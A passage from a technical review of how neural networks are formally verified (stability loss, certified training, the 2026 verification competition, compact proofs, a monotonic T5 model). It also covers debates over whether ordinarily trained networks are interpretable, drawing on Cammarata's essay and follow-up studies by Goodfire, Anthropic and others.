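Xiao and colleagues attribute the early gains to weight sparsity, because fewer nonzero weights leave the verifier with fewer variables. But the L1 penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable units, so sparsity is only part of the explanation. In the next row, which tests sparsity more cleanly, setting small weights to zero halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable units almost unchanged.

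The last measure targets unstable units directly. Their number has no useful gradient, so the researchers used a smooth substitute:

stability loss = sum over units of −tanh(1 + lower bound × upper bound)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A unit with bounds of −1 and 2 is unstable. The product of its bounds is −2, so it adds −tanh(1 − 2) ≈ 0.76 to the loss. A unit with bounds of 0.5 and 2 is stable. The product of its bounds is 1, so it adds −tanh(1 + 1) ≈ −0.96. Training therefore pushes the two bounds towards the same sign.

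With this score, training could lower the loss by shrinking a unit's bounds instead of moving them to one side of zero. A unit with bounds of −0.01 and 0.01 adds −0.76, nearly as low a value as a stable unit adds, but the verifier still has to consider both cases. The table's counts come from the verifier and not from the loss, so they show that many units did become stable.

Xiao and colleagues also tested larger changes to MNIST images and ran tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each cell gives the result without the stability loss, then with it.

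| Images and limit | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Proved accuracy (%) | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 6.4 → 0.5 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 9.4 → 1.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 11.8 → 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 21.8 → 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 82.9 → 22.3 |

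The loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST, but only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. These figures leave out the time the verifier needs to set up each problem. Including setup, verification on MNIST became about 2.4 to 3 times faster.

On CIFAR-10 with the larger limit, the stability loss nearly tripled proved accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Proofs and successful attacks together put the true share of robust images between 7.1% and 31.3% without the loss, and between 20.3% and 22.7% with it. The loss narrowed the uncertainty about the network's robustness, but may not have improved it and may even have reduced it.

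Larger networks were harder to verify. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a larger network trained with the stability loss withstood slightly more attacks than the small one, but its proved accuracy on the first 1,000 images was only 59.6%.

### Putting the bounds in the loss

Most recent methods use interval arithmetic to train against the worst case. Suppose the bounds put the correct class's score between 3 and 5 and the only other class's score between 1 and 4. In the worst case, the correct class loses by 3 to 4. The verified loss is the ordinary classification loss for those two scores, log(1 + e) = 1.31, and training lowers it by pulling the two ranges apart. One leading method, MTL-IBP, combines this with adversarial training:

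total loss = α × verified loss + (1 − α) × loss on attacked images

A higher α puts more emphasis on proof. Another method, SABR, computes bounds for only a small region around an attacked image. These bounds can miss the worst case, so the property has to be proved with a separate verifier after training.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that these methods have improved less in recent years than claimed, especially for large ε. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for proved accuracy, but earlier papers usually compared a single setting of each. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for each method's best settings across the whole trade-off, and often beat the published results. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

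Results have improved since 2018. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for networks trained with MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% proved accuracy for ε = 2/255, and another reached 57.2% and 35.5% for ε = 8/255. Some of the improvement over Xiao and colleagues' networks comes from better verifiers and a longer time limit (1,000 seconds instead of 120).

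Verification remains a bottleneck even for networks trained to make it easier. Widening the first of these networks raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowered its proved accuracy to 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of images, up from 6.6%.

### The networks that verifiers handle

The 2026 competition set 3,373 problems in its main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks included:

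| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 |
| Small transformers for images | 68,000–76,000 |
| Convolutional networks for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million |

These are the sizes that organisers entered, and a tool may have failed on some of the problems for each network. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers are small because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The designers also replaced the usual normalisation step, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

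A proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the competition's winner, none from the runner-up, and 94 from the fourth-place tool. Researchers built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that other software can check.

### Understanding as a route to shorter proofs

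The proofs so far use little knowledge of how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could shorten a proof. They used ordinary training to teach 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

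The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 41 times as much as a 47. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, which is a stronger kind of claim than robustness around chosen test images.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy (%) |
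|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9 |
| Check only simple sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3 |
| Also use the account of attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2 |

The second proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, the proof checks sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. The third proof also uses the finding that numbers well below the largest get little attention. It groups these numbers together and assumes the worst case for what the model copies from them.

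Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs tended to leave less of the model's behaviour unexplained. One group of proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely, although the correlation was moderate.

Compact proofs give researchers a strict test of an explanation. Ablation can make a misleading circuit look right, as in the replication of the weight-sparse transformers, but a compact proof assumes that whatever it leaves unexplained takes the worst possible value. A wrong explanation can't produce a false bound, only a weak one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

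The worst-case assumption is also the method's main weakness. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in a network, which would make deeper models much harder to prove things about. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which would give up the guarantee.

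Training a network to have a simple mechanism might reduce the errors that a proof must bound. Gross and colleagues didn't test this, and their models already had far simpler mechanisms than a language model does.

### A monotonic language model

A function is monotonic if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. If every input to a monotonic network lies in a known range, the lowest output occurs when all the inputs are at their lowest, and the highest when all are at their highest. A proof can therefore bound the outputs by running the network twice instead of checking an exponential number of cases.

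Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, applied this constraint to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. They replaced each MLP layer with one that reads the model's internal state along a fixed set of directions, processes those readings and adds the result back. The processing uses only activation functions that never decrease and weights that are never negative:

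weight = log(1 + e^v)

Training can set v to any number, but the weight stays positive. A unit can't compute 2a − 3b, for example, because raising b would lower its output. The researchers left attention unconstrained so that the model could still handle words such as "not".

They then attacked the model as it summarised 100 news articles. The attack used gradients to choose up to five tokens and replace them with more damaging ones. The constrained model's performance worsened by more than 10% on 19% of the articles, compared with 63% for a model fine-tuned in the same way without the constraint and 69% for the original T5-small. With the constraint, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries, fell slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2.

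These measurements don't amount to guarantees, and Cooper and colleagues say they provide no formal robustness certificates. They prove only that each constrained layer is monotonic along the chosen directions. The proof doesn't extend to the whole model because attention isn't monotonic. Even a fully monotonic model might not be robust. For example, a model that multiplies every input by 1,000 is monotonic but greatly magnifies small changes.

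The measured gain may also be partly an artefact of the attack. The researchers attribute the gain to the constraint weakening the gradients that the attack follows. If so, harmful replacements may still exist but be harder for this attack to find. A better test would include attacks that don't need the model's gradients, such as reusing replacements that worked on the unconstrained model. The other attack they tried, adding the same short phrase to every input, barely affected any of the models. Their abstract refers to jailbreak attacks, but they didn't try to make the model produce forbidden content in either experiment.

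### Easier to prove, no easier to read

If every ReLU is stable on an image, the network acts as a single linear function for all the allowed changes to that image. A verifier can find the worst case of a linear function quickly, even if the function has thousands of coefficients that a person can't interpret. The units that are on can also differ from one image to the next. The stability loss doesn't give any of them a recognisable role, so it does little to help a researcher understand how the network distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

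One of the competition's benchmarks, Relusplitter, shows how separate the two goals are. It rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the network's outputs don't change.

Sparse weights can make a network easier to verify and its circuits easier to trace. But readable structure doesn't guarantee a quick proof: the solver that checked code extracted from Transformer Programs slowed down sharply on longer sequences. Compact proofs connect verification and understanding more closely, because a person's explanation of the model shortens the proof.

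### Behaviour without a formal statement

Robustness to pixel changes can be proved partly because it is easy to state. A few numbers define the set of allowed images, and the right answer is one label. The aircraft networks have five inputs and five possible pieces of advice, so their designers could also state ten requirements simply, as input ranges and conditions on the outputs.

A requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" has no exact definition. A proof would need to define the prompts it covers and give a rule that decides, for every possible answer, whether it counts as help. Gross and colleagues' method can bound any measure of performance, but only once someone has specified that measure formally. Developers could let a second model judge the answers, but the theorem would be about the judge's scores, including any mistaken ones. A language model's average loss on a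 fixed set of texts does have an exact definition, but a low loss doesn't make a model safe.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows what kind of property researchers can state today. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels the list. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained the lists for those rewordings. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

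## How readable ordinarily trained networks are

Most methods that train a network for structure reduce its accuracy somewhat or require a lot of computation. These drawbacks are hard to justify if a network trained only on its task is already readable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks are already largely readable. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

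### The evidence for superposition

Researchers have long known that some neurons are readable without special training. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) gives the example of neurons that respond to images of cats but not to other kinds of image. Other neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. The best-known one, in Google's 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented this neuron as a mixture.

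Researchers took a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. Consistent with this, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

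The other famous evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron should recover it from that combination of neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns as it learns. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the trained neuron looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps.

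The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons, which Cammarata blames on its architecture. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that each neuron in a smaller network responds to more unrelated things.

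This is the most persuasive part of the essay because it compares networks that differ only in architecture or size. The comparison also implies that networks trained without a structural objective can differ greatly in readability, so a fair test of special training should use a modern architecture for the ordinary network.

### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A neuron in many current models multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value:

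activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the gate is 4 and the up value is −2, the activation is SiLU(4) × −2, or about −7.9. The same neuron can be strongly positive on other inputs, and each sign is called a pole. A neuron that has one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative therefore counts as two readable poles.

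In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He stresses that these shares depend on whether the auditor counts weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives it more jobs. Some jobs also appeared unrelated because of errors in the tool. A tool that used only earlier words missed that the *Titanic* neuron often fires when the next word is "boat".

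Earlier results were far less encouraging. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI tried to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short explanations predicted more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same model. The increase must therefore come from better tools, a looser standard or both. A neuron can have one main meaning even if no short explanation predicts half the variation in its activation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

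IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a similar objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still looked to him like mixtures of meanings. A patient interpreter can find something in common among almost any set of examples. Checking an explanation on examples the interpreter hasn't seen guards against this.

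### Predicting what a neuron will do

In November, Goodfire published tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) first measured how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest activations to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by 2.9%.

To find out what each neuron does, they then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

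Finally, AI research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether another model could use it:

- In the detection test, the model had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- In the simulation test, the model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing strong activations with these predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
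- In the writing test, the model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation and writing tests are demanding because a vague description is unlikely to give the right activation strengths or produce record activations. The detection test is easier. The description "American states" could separate passages about Colorado from random text, but not from passages about Utah. All three tests are most informative about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that strong activations have most of the effect on the model, and that the descriptions become less precise as activations weaken. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

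Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. Its *intentional design* says that it is developing technology to steer how models train, and IBTimes UK puts its February valuation at $1.25 billion. The November paper's five authors, including Cammarata, all work there. However, the model they studied is open, so outsiders can check their work.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), from an outside group, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

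| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also points out that Goodfire's 92.2% figure leaves out one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same loss.

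In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. The group hasn't checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire studied, and thinks it may not.

These results qualify the claim of sparsity but don't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately. By the group's counts, a full account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, so much work would remain even after someone had described every neuron.

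### Connections that mislead

A reader also has to know how the parts of a network affect one another. In a transformer, these effects pass through the residual stream. The direct connection between two parts is a virtual weight:

virtual weight = (direction the first part writes) · (direction the second part reads)

If three outputs read from a stream of two numbers, the directions they read can't all be perpendicular to each other. A token that writes (1, 0) to raise one output may therefore also raise another, which reads along (0.6, 0.8), by 60% as much. The virtual weight between the token and that second output is called an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

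In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer. Because they regard MLP neurons as polysemantic, they replaced them with a transcoder, a post-hoc tool that imitates an MLP using features meant to be easier to read. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

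One of these runs from the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights might therefore wrongly conclude that the model has learned to write "INutions". When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", other parts of the network outweigh this connection.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions:

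effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var(a)

Here a is what the weight adds to each possible next token's score, and the variance is calculated using the model's probabilities for those tokens. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token. If that token has a probability of 10%, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the effectiveness is half of that, 0.045. If its probability is 0.01%, the effectiveness is only about 0.00005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it always promotes a token that the rest of the model makes very improbable.

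A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

Across the whole model, size alone was a poor guide to which weights mattered, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For one feature that fires on new lines, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path almost exactly cancelled their effect, so the feature depends on position much less than these weights suggest. Some large weights did match what the feature detects. For instance, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the pieces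 that make up Chinese characters.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. But the remaining 30% is about 100 million weights, over 30 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, so better filtering is unlikely to leave only a few. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how they divided the model into parts, and a different division might need far fewer connections. The model is also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training ended, so the proportions may differ in larger models.

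This result may be compatible with Goodfire's, because neurons could be readable while the weights between them are misleading. That could happen if features overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, as Linsefors (2026) expects in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a similar view in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He describes MLPs as fairly tractable but expects attention and the residual stream to need other tools.

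### From readable neurons to readable computations

Ordinary networks score only slightly above chance on clusterability, so their neurons, even when individually readable, don't fall into groups that a person could study one at a time. Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that describing each neuron may miss what neurons do in combination. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan only when it fires together with one that responds to socks.

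*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two more sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could name most neurons and still not be able to explain most of what the model does. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that descriptions that work on one dataset may not cover the new and harmful behaviour that interpretability is supposed to explain.

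*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, looks at whole computations and finds that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. This removes one reason for translating an ordinary model into other units before studying it. But both kinds of circuit describe ordinary models, so the result doesn't show how they compare with the circuits of a model trained for structure.

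To settle that, researchers would need an ordinary model with a modern architecture and a specially trained model that predicts the same text equally well. They would describe the neurons of both and test the descriptions on new text, including near misses and unfamiliar inputs. They would also trace the same behaviours in both models, hold the circuits to the same standard of faithfulness, and count the neurons and connections a person has to follow. Neither Gao and colleagues' comparison, which found a 16-fold difference in circuit size, nor Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of single weights meets all these conditions.

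If the ordinary model's circuits were almost as small as the sparse model's, sparse training would add little readability while using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. If the ordinary model's neurons were just as readable but its circuits were many times larger, sparse training would have an advantage that tests of single neurons can't detect.
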